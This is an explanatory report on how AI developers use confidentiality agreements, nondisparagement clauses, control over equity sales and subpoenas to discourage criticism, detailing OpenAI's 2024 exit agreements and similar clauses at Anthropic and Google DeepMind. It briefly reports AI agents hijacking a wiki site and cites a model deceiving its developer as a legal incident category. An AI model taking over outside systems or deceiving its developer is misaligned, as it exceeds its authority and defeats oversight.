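# Legal and Contractual Pressure by AI Developers on Critics and Former Staff

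## How information about safety breaches leaves an AI company

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety commitments. For example, they name the tests they will run on a new model before release and the results that would make them hold it back. A breach is a developer's failure to do what those commitments, or the law, require. Since 2024, former employees and nonprofit groups have accused developers of using confidentiality agreements, clauses against criticism, dismissal, and demands for evidence in lawsuits to keep people quiet about breaches. These tools are all ordinary in American business. The companies reply, with some justification, that they have secrets worth keeping and a right to defend themselves in court.

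### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Most of the evidence of a breach is inside the company. Test results are in internal databases, and an engineer's objection to a launch date may exist only in a chat channel. Outsiders can probe a model once it is on sale, but they can't tell from the product whether anybody ran a particular test before release. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped build a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to spot its risks. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law paper, argues more broadly that whistleblowing works particularly well where insiders know far more than everyone else, as in cases of corporate wrongdoing.

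Without insiders, the public mostly learns what the company chooses to disclose. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, complained of this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held a great deal of non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, had only weak duties to share some of it with governments, and had no duty to share any of it with civil society.

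In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. But the definition of an incident is narrow. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, it covers mainly events that have already hurt someone or damaged property, plus cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Skipping a safety test would not count. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of those assessments, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

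Companies sometimes withhold bad news. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, conclude that under voluntary self-policing a developer shares what it wants and hides the rest. They work professionally with whistleblowers, which might be a reason to discount their conclusion a little. Anthropic makes a similar but milder admission in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it cannot publicly share all the information relevant to its safety work.

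### One skipped test and the ways it could come out

Suppose a developer has promised, in its published framework, to test every new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor announces a launch. Managers skip the test on the final version, reuse the result from an earlier one, and publish a report stating that the new model passed. Ines, an engineer on the testing team, knows what happened. (The company and Ines are both invented.)

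Whether the law protects an employee who reports a safety breach depends on whom she tells as well as what she says. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* divides the possible recipients into the employer, a government body, and the public, which includes anyone outside the company and the relevant authorities. This last group is an odd one, since it includes both a discreet technical evaluator and a national newspaper. California law divides recipients in roughly the same way. Generally, only a report made inside the company or to the government can be a protected disclosure, meaning one for which the law prohibits retaliation.

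**Internal complaint.** Ines would probably start here. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, which pays awards to people who report fraud. Three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to deal with the problem inside their own organisations. LawAI explains that SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and brief the board every quarter. An internal complaint breaks no confidentiality agreement, because no information leaves the company. But Ines could still be dismissed, or punished less openly with a bad review. Anonymity may not protect her much, because if only six people knew about the skipped test, her managers would have few people to suspect.

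**Regulator.** If the complaint brings no result, Ines can write to California's Attorney General. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own published framework or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so her report of a suspected violation would be a protected disclosure. Before SB 53, she would have had a much weaker claim to protection. A few months before the law passed, Bullock and Arnold analyzed a similar case, in which a company misrepresents alarming test results, and found it highly uncertain that the company had done anything illegal.

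A nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal confidential information, can hinder reporting at this step. If the wording is broad enough, it appears to forbid even a report to the state, and Ines may not know that a court might read it differently. A contractor doing the same job would be less protected, because California's whistleblower rules cover only employees. Even if a report is made to the regulator, it may never reach the public.

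**Outside evaluator.** Some developers let independent specialists examine their models before or after release. METR, a nonprofit, is the best-known example. Evaluators get access by agreement with the developer, so they too have to keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, from public to internally siloed. How much evaluators can publish depends on their agreement with the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. For a later assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) notes that the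 evaluators were free to disclose whether it had done so.

The terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 for a METR team with employee-like access are even looser. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying that it gives up its veto and keeps only a right to redact material in narrow, predefined categories. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. At a company with that arrangement, Ines could walk over and tell the evaluators about the test.

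If an employee shares confidential information with an evaluator without permission, she has disclosed it to a private third party, and the company can invoke the NDA, dismiss her, or do both. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects such a disclosure and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

If Ines talks to a journalist, her legal position is the same, but the disclosure is more public. The journalist has signed nothing with the developer and can print what an evaluator would have to redact. Ines is still bound by the NDA and could still be fired. Her main protection is that the company may not find out who talked.

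**Watchdog group.** A nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety could publicise the skipped test or take it to lawmakers. The risks to Ines are much the same as with a journalist, but the group is now at risk too, because it keeps emails and notes. If these might be relevant to a lawsuit the developer is fighting, the developer can seek them in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. It would use a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, which can be sent to a non-party, a person or group that is neither plaintiff nor defendant. OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to its nonprofit critics were demands of this sort. A subpoena is therefore used later than the other instruments and is directed at the people Ines told, although Ines's name may well be in their files.

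An employee could resign and speak publicly under their own name. The company could no longer dismiss them, but their nondisclosure agreement (NDA) would usually still apply. They may also have signed a nondisparagement clause on leaving, which is a promise not to criticise the company, even by making true statements or citing public facts.

### Two kinds of silence

People often run nondisclosure and nondisparagement together, partly because companies tend to put them in the same document. They forbid different things. Take this sentence from Ines, a year after she left:

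> "The model's score on our unpublished biology test was the best I have ever seen, and the team deserved a prize for it."

That breaks an NDA, since the score is confidential, and it disparages nobody. Now take this one:

> "The company's public safety report is four pages long, and I think that is a disgrace."

Anyone can download the report and count the pages, so Ines has revealed nothing. She has still broken a nondisparagement clause. (If she announces that her managers skipped the test, she breaks both.)

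A former employee bound by an NDA can still discuss what is already public and give her opinion of it, which may carry weight because of where she used to work. A nondisparagement clause bars her from criticizing the company even when she relies only on public information, and if it has no end date, it binds her for life.

### Why equity gives a company leverage

Employees who sign such a clause when leaving an AI company usually do so because of their equity, meaning shares or share-like units that make up part of their pay. Equity vests over time, which means the employee earns it by staying. Say Ines joined with a grant of 4,000 units that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after three, 3,000 have vested and the other 1,000 lapse. The vested units are pay for work she has already done, and most people would assume that nobody can take them back.

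At $200 a unit, Ines has $600,000 on paper, but she can't spend it until she can sell her equity. If the company were listed, she could sell her shares on an exchange the same day. Private companies' shares have no such market, and the companies commonly restrict sales to outsiders. Holders then wait for a stock market listing, a buyer for the whole company, or a tender offer, which is an organised sale where they can turn their equity into cash.

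A company can use a former employee's equity to put pressure on her in two ways. It can threaten to cancel her vested units, if its documents allow that. Or it can let her keep them but exclude her from tender offers, perhaps for years, which leaves her with no way to sell them. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was about vested equity.

### Silence without a penalty

These instruments can work without being used, because people may stay silent for fear of the consequences. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the agreement can still be a powerful deterrent. Ines can't know in advance how a judge would rule, but she can be fairly sure that finding out would be expensive. LawAI also suggests that some companies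 adopt very broad NDAs out of caution and deter whistleblowers without meaning to.

A chilling effect is also hard to measure. People who decide to stay silent leave no record that they had something to say, so the known cases come disproportionately from people who spoke anyway.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For an AI developer, this includes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods used to train it. According to LawAI, if the law protected every employee disclosure about frontier models, a rival could acquire all of this information by hiring one well-placed engineer, and developers would have less reason to pay for research.

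Security is the other main reason for withholding information, and the public shares the company's interest in it. A detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon might be useful to someone trying to build one. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything, saying that some information could help malicious actors and that facts about computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

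In Ines's case, these reasons cover the test questions and the model's answers. They hardly cover the fact that nobody ran the test, which would do little to help a terrorist or a competitor. But that fact alone is easy to dismiss. To show that the omission mattered, Ines might have to describe what the earlier version could do, which the company has good reason to keep secret. A confidential way to report to someone competent would avoid much of this problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that the state's governor appointed, recommends clarity about how to report safely because it can both serve accountability and protect secrets. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also concedes that trade secrets deserve protection, and that staff should begin with an anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert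 body, if such a process exists.

Neither trade secrets nor security can justify a ban on criticism that rests entirely on public facts. A company that wants a nondisparagement clause needs another reason, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding a public dispute with departing staff.

The case for subpoenas rests on fairness in court. In a lawsuit involving a developer, people outside the case may hold relevant documents, and US procedure lets either side ask for them. An AI company has as much right to do this as any other litigant. But responding to a subpoena takes time and means paying lawyers, whatever it turns up, and that burden is far heavier for a nonprofit with a handful of staff than for a large developer.

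## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI with vested equity had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing that equity, which in some cases was worth millions of dollars. The promise was secret, so hardly any outsiders knew of it until Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, described it on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Five days later, Vox published her second report, along with leaked documents.

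The arrangement is spread across more than one document. The published part of the equity rules does not mention criticism, and the document that bans criticism looks at first like a routine waiver of lawsuits. Suppose that Ines, the invented engineer with 3,000 vested units worth $600,000, works at OpenAI and resigns early in 2024.

### The equity rules

OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, which had a stake in Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets the rules for individual employees who leave and who hold part of that stake through the holding company. A quarter of a grant vests after one year and the rest vests monthly over the next three years.

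When Ines resigns, she loses any vote in the holding company and any general right to see its books, but she keeps her claim on the money. Under section 7.5(c), she then has 60 days to sign a general release giving up her legal claims against the company. If she misses the deadline, her vested units drop to zero, backdated to the day she left, and she must pay back any distributions she has received on them since then.

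Employers often ask departing employees to sign a general release of legal claims, usually in return for severance pay. OpenAI's version requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement protects a few of the employee's rights, such as the right to sue over things that happen after they leave, but the section otherwise puts no limit on what OpenAI can add to the release. An employee who read this on joining would have expected to give up legal claims, but would have had little reason to expect that they would also have to promise silence.

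OpenAI had other ways to take away vested equity. Vox summarised one clause as letting the company wipe out the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. The published text is a little narrower and covers only people the company removes from membership on certain grounds. But one of those grounds is the company's good-faith judgment that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and a company might well think that about a prominent critic.

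Another clause, section 7.8(g), let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time, at "Fair Market Value" and in its sole discretion. In CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), former employees said that whenever they received a grant, they had to send the US tax authority a form putting its fair market value at $0. The $0 figure made the clause alarming, and some former employees asked whether OpenAI could buy them out for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0, and a grant's value may change in the years after it is received.

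### What the release contained

In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees that their health insurance would end and that they should return their key cards and laptops. It also told them that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, then its general counsel, signed the letter.

The General Release is a separate document of 25 paragraphs. American contract law normally requires each side to give something, called consideration, in exchange for the other's promise. Under paragraph 1, OpenAI's consideration is that the employee "will retain all equity Units" that have already vested, so Ines receives equity she had earned before the document existed.

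In return she gives up every claim against OpenAI that the law allows her to give up, known or unknown, including claims for defamation, fraud, wrongful termination and whistleblowing. She may still talk to government agencies and take part in their investigations, but she waives any money from claims that an agency brings on her behalf. (OpenAI's agreements became the subject of a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024.)

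The nondisparagement promise is in paragraph 14, under a sentence about not interfering with OpenAI's suppliers and investors. Ines agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, directors, employees, equity holders and affiliates. The promise has no end date, which is why Piper called it a ban for life, and no exception for true statements. The only exceptions are for court and agency orders, which Ines must report to OpenAI's HR department, and for rights she cannot legally waive, such as the right to organise with co-workers.

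How much this bans is arguable. The statements must be made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which may not cover sober, factual criticism. One former employee who signed, now at the evaluator METR, took roughly that view. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post asking former staff to say whether they were still under the clause, this person recalled thinking it absurd that OpenAI could sue over a true and reasonable statement. The post itself first interpreted the sentence about interference as banning anything that might damage OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the sentence was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the post was updated to include his objection and acknowledge that he might be right.

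Under paragraph 10, Ines must keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". She may tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she is liable if any of them talks. She may not tell a colleague who is thinking of resigning. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Strictly, the wording covers only the terms, not the document's existence, but Ines could hardly explain why she was declining to comment on OpenAI without revealing a term.

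Paragraph 12 is an NDA. It covers trade secrets but also "policies", "staffing" and "practices", and only OpenAI's chief operating officer can give permission to disclose any of it. The confidentiality agreement that Ines signed when she joined also stays in force.

Signing doesn't make her equity safe either. If OpenAI establishes that she has broken the agreement, paragraph 11 entitles it to damages, its legal fees and the return of what it gave her under the agreement, which means the vested units. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the dispute without a jury, probably in a closed hearing.

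### Seven days to decide

The equity rules and the exit letter give Ines 60 days to deliver a release that OpenAI finds acceptable. Paragraph 24 of the release makes it void unless she signs within seven days. On day eight she would formally still have 53 days left, but only OpenAI could supply another acceptable release.

Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that they had to be signed "within 7 days". Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told by email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was just following the rules. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

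A week is very little time to find a lawyer, explain a two-company equity structure and get advice on 25 paragraphs. Most people signed, and in paragraph 9 they confirmed that they were acting without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

One former employee declined to sign, hired a lawyer and challenged the agreement. OpenAI then sent him different papers that no longer made his vested units depend on signing. But if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

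### Control over who could sell

The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI broad power over sales of equity. Under section 7.9, the manager, an OpenAI company, decides the timing and price of a tender offer, how many units people can sell, and who may take part. Section 7.2 requires the company's consent for every transfer, so holders can't quietly sell to somebody else.

Vox pointed out that a company that shuts someone out of tender offers can still truthfully say it has never taken back anybody's vested equity. Exclusion is also easier to do quietly, because the person just isn't invited to the sale, while cancelling their units leaves a record and gives them something definite to sue over.

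OpenAI was already treating former staff differently from current staff in equity sales. By June 2024 it had held three rounds of sales, the first in mid-2021 and the latest between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees usually sold months after current ones. CNBC found that in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. People who had gone to competitors dealt directly with a buyer outside the official tender. The exit papers also limited the sales to people who complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

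OpenAI said that handling current staff first avoided delaying their sale. The law also required it to give every participant in a tender the same information, which had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft. That seems a fair reason to exclude a rival's employees, but it doesn't explain why the right to sell should depend on a promise not to criticise the company. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but would be far from the only private company to do so with resales of its equity.

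On 10 June a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed on leaving. But the papers described people who didn't sign as ineligible, so this assurance may not have covered them.

### What it cost to refuse

A leaver could put a rough price on refusing. Call the value of her vested equity V, and call p the chance, as she sees it, that OpenAI takes the equity away if she doesn't sign. Her expected loss is p × V. If she keeps the units but cannot sell them, they are worth less to her, so the value of being able to sell, S, belongs in the sum too:

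cost of refusing = p × V + S

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. He later wrote that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If the family's net worth were $2 million, V would be $1.7 million. The $2 million figure and every value of p here are invented for illustration.

If p is 10 percent, p × V is $170,000. At 1 percent it is $17,000, and at 50 percent it is $850,000. The estimate of S uses another invented figure, that being locked out of every tender offer makes the units worth 30 percent less to someone who would like to buy a house before OpenAI lists on a stock market. If p is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that she still has the units, so S is 0.9 × 0.3 × $1.7 million, or $459,000. The total is $629,000, and most of it comes from the company's power over sales, so a company could give up cancellation altogether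 and keep much of its leverage.

The average loss, p × V, also understates how much the risk matters to a family with nearly everything in one asset. Economists often assume, as a rough model, that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. On that assumption, a family with $2 million would pay about $346,000 to remove a 10 percent chance of being left with $300,000, which is twice p × V.

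A departing employee who gave up her vested equity by refusing to sign would keep only the freedom to criticise OpenAI on the basis of public facts, since the NDA she signed on her first day would still apply. Most people would rarely use that freedom. Kokotajlo said that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future but wasn't yet sure what he would say.

So nearly everybody signs, which leaves the company with nobody to punish. OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity may be true, but the record would be the same whether nobody at the company meant to carry out the threat or the threat worked so well that nobody had to. Departing employees also had little chance of learning about that record, because most of the people who could have told them how OpenAI behaved after someone signed, or tried not to, were bound by the secrecy clause.

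The weak point of the sum is p, since it depends on what a person believes, and some people weren't afraid at all. The former employee at METR was pretty sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could claw back equity or block a sale, and could not recall a decision that fear of a financial penalty had affected, so for them p was about zero. They thought signing probably still had some effect, even without a financial threat, because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information.

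### How the terms became public

Kokotajlo left in the spring of 2024 and wrote online that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) He then confirmed publicly that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing. The agreement's design was flawed because the secrecy clause was part of the document itself, so anyone who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo had, knew about the agreement without having promised to hide it.

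In mid-May, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned along with Jan Leike. The two had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control. Leike's entire announcement was "I resigned," and people outside the company spent several days guessing at what had happened. On Friday 17 May, Leike said he was worried that OpenAI was moving away from a safety-focused culture, so the exit agreements evidently did not silence everyone. Piper published her first report the same day.

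OpenAI first replied after publication, when a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a nondisparagement agreement. Piper's sources close to the company considered this a policy change. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in a post on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and promised that it would not. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

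Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, gave staff a different date for the discovery. In a message that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019 and wrote, "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took the blame for how long it had lasted. If he was right, people at OpenAI knew about the problem weeks before the public did. The company announced its correction only after Piper's report.

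Her second report, on 22 May, compared these apologies with the signatures on the documents. Kwon had signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. The three signatures on the signature page of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, were all Altman's. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, but the company did not answer directly.

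The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. The cancellation clause is about fifty pages into the legal agreement that Altman signed, and chief executives sign many things that their lawyers have drafted. His signature proves that he approved the clause, but not that he read it or knew what HR was telling people who asked for more time. Kwon was the company's top lawyer, and the letter with his name on it is short, dates from 2024 and states the condition in plain English. It is hard to see how he could have signed it without knowing that OpenAI made vested equity depend on a release. He might conceivably not have known how much else the release contained, but Altman apologized for the threat to equity, which is in the letter.

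Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the contract at a regular staff meeting on the day of the second report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). An employee who resigned in early June told colleagues on the company's Slack that after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

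On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The promise therefore covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also said publicly that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

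A mutual clause is one in which OpenAI has also promised not to disparage the employee. The exception for these clauses explains why Bloomberg wrote that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. It is defensible, because employees who negotiated a mutual promise got something for their silence, and OpenAI could reasonably want to stay protected if it was still bound itself. But people with the standing to negotiate such terms tend to be senior. Piper wrote in an online discussion soon afterwards that the mutual agreements included Sutskever's and probably those of the former OpenAI staff who now lead Anthropic. If so, OpenAI did not release some of the people with the most to tell.

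The messages also differed in scope. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement, which sounds broad but only states an intention. In others, it released the recipient only from the promises not to disparage OpenAI or solicit its staff, so the waiver of legal claims and the duty to keep the terms secret remained in force.

One former employee, commenting under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, wanted to say publicly that they had received the release email. They then noticed that they were apparently still barred from revealing that there had been anything to release them from. They asked HR for permission and got it. Other former employees may not have thought to ask, or may not have wanted to.

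It was also unclear whether an email from HR could change the release, because paragraph 19 allows changes only in a writing signed by both parties. How a court would treat the email is part of the wider question of whether such clauses are enforceable.

Ines still had to keep company information confidential, so she could not safely tell a reporter that her managers had skipped a test.

OpenAI's May statement did not address its power to decide who could take part in tender offers. Vox called on the company to promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign an exit agreement or for criticising the company. In late May a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender events "under any circumstances", and if so, which. He had received no answer when CNBC wrote about him on 11 June, although OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

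About a week later, the company changed its rules in a document described by CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former employees who now worked for competitors would be in the same group as other former employees. OpenAI would also not enforce any provision that forced people to sell at fair market value, and would rewrite its documents to reflect this. That change addressed the fear of a buyout at $0.

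If holders wanted to sell more equity than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would still give current employees priority and reduce the amount that others, including former employees, could sell. The document also left unclear who could join the company's "donation rounds", in which current employees had been able to give vested equity to charity and get a tax benefit.

The change is substantial, but only in how OpenAI said it would use its power. CNBC reported a promise to redraft the buyout clause, but no such promise about section 7.9, which lets the manager pick the participants in each tender. Former employees who held equity in July 2024 were therefore relying on the company's policy and on the embarrassment that reversing it would cause.

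### Whether the release held

By the end of May, only a handful of people had publicly confirmed receiving the release email, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that OpenAI might have left some former employees out. Piper disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the release had all since told her that they were freed, and many others had confirmed the same to her. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but they could get a release by writing to HR.

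Piper had more contact with former staff than any other outsider and no obvious motive to make OpenAI look good, so her account deserves a lot of weight, though it covers only the people who talked to her. She also pointed out that OpenAI would have gained very little by secretly holding some people to the clause after announcing the opposite, and would have had trouble hiding it.

Later share sales provide evidence of how OpenAI applied its tender-offer policy. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that about 400 current and former employees were due to sell up to $10 million each in shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. Former staff now had the same $10 million limit that current staff had before. The sellers could include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his colleagues, all former OpenAI employees running a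 direct competitor. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, described plans for a larger sale in August 2025, again with former employees among the sellers, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

These sales show that OpenAI let former employees take part, but not that it let all of them. The best evidence would be whether a well-known critic who applied to sell was allowed to. OpenAI was worth about $86 billion in February 2024, and its value had grown almost sixfold by August 2025. Ignoring dilution from new units, the V in Kokotajlo's calculation would have grown with it, so for anyone still holding units, even a small remaining p would mean a larger expected loss than it used to.

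Some former employees did criticize OpenAI publicly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. These accusations were plainly disparaging, and a year earlier the standard release would have given each of them a strong reason to stay out of the case. However, twelve is a small fraction of the people who have left OpenAI, and those who felt least free to speak would not have signed the brief.

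In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked at OpenAI, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he still had equity there. Owning that equity did not stop him from criticizing the industry its value depends on. His case is weak evidence about the 2024 release, since he may have left OpenAI after the company dropped the clause.

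Former employees with a large stake in an AI company have a reason to keep quiet even if they have signed nothing, because they lose money if the public stops trusting the company. Coxon drew attention to this pressure when he said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would vest.

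## Nondisparagement clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

After OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clause in May 2024, people who followed the field began to ask what its competitors made their staff sign. At least two had similar terms. Anthropic put nondisparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and Google DeepMind put them in the employment contracts of some London staff. Neither company seems to have threatened anyone's vested equity.

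### Severance pay at Anthropic

At the end of June 2024, the head of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, posted that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity. A researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 then confirmed signing a secret nondisparagement agreement, but did not think the company had acted that badly.

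Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on the forum in early July that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had, however, included standard nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. The company had come to think that this conflicted with its mission, he wrote, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Jack Clark, another cofounder, confirmed on Twitter that this was Anthropic's official position.

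Anthropic therefore began addressing its nondisparagement clauses about two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI. The public learned of this a month later, after someone asked. One commenter complained that Anthropic should have spoken up as soon as the OpenAI story broke.

Another commenter, who had a startup, gave the best defence of the original terms. This person had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both included nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. The commenter argued that dismissals get messy, and that a company often can't answer a former employee's public account without risking a lawsuit or revealing facts about other staff. Confidentiality also stops the next person from demanding the same payment. Anyone who prefers to be free to speak can decline the money, and loses only a few weeks' or months' pay they hadn't yet earned. This seems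 right about the pay, but it's a weaker argument for secrecy, because a company can keep the amount confidential without hiding the nondisparagement clause.

McCandlish said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. The researcher who left in 2022 disagreed, saying that their agreement had explicitly barred them from discussing its existence or terms. In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement, in effect conceding that it had. The researcher suspected that McCandlish hadn't known about the agreement. McCandlish did not say how many people had signed one. Another former employee, who left in mid-2023, was never offered one.

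Anthropic conceded less than OpenAI. It let everyone who had signed a nondisparagement clause disclose that fact, and it promised not to enforce the clause against people who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. It did not announce a general release from the clause, although it fully released the researcher who left in 2022. Like OpenAI, it kept mutual agreements in force. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, had to ask HR for a release or guess whether the criticism counted as a safety concern.

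In October 2024, Anthropic added a similar promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published framework for handling catastrophic risks. Under that version, a nondisparagement clause could not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the current version as similar to the previous ones, so the promise probably still stands. Anthropic has also published a policy for staff to report breaches of the framework internally. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that this reporting policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

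### A lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in London in May 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient. She resigned on 20 October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she resigned over Google's current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. These include Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel, and an April 2026 contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

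In 2025, Google deleted its published commitment to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, so Liguori was not reporting a breach. Newspapers had already covered both contracts, so she could make most of her case without revealing secrets, and an NDA would not have prevented that criticism. But her employment contract also had a nondisparagement clause, which she told the BBC in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She decided to ignore the clause.

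According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), a second DeepMind researcher resigned over the military work the same month, and British colleagues began checking their own contracts. Some found the same clause, and on 3 November The Washington Post reported that they were protesting against it.

The Post relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The contract's ban on publicly criticising the company continued indefinitely after the job ended, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced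 From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reported that many of the staff had signed as a condition of being hired.

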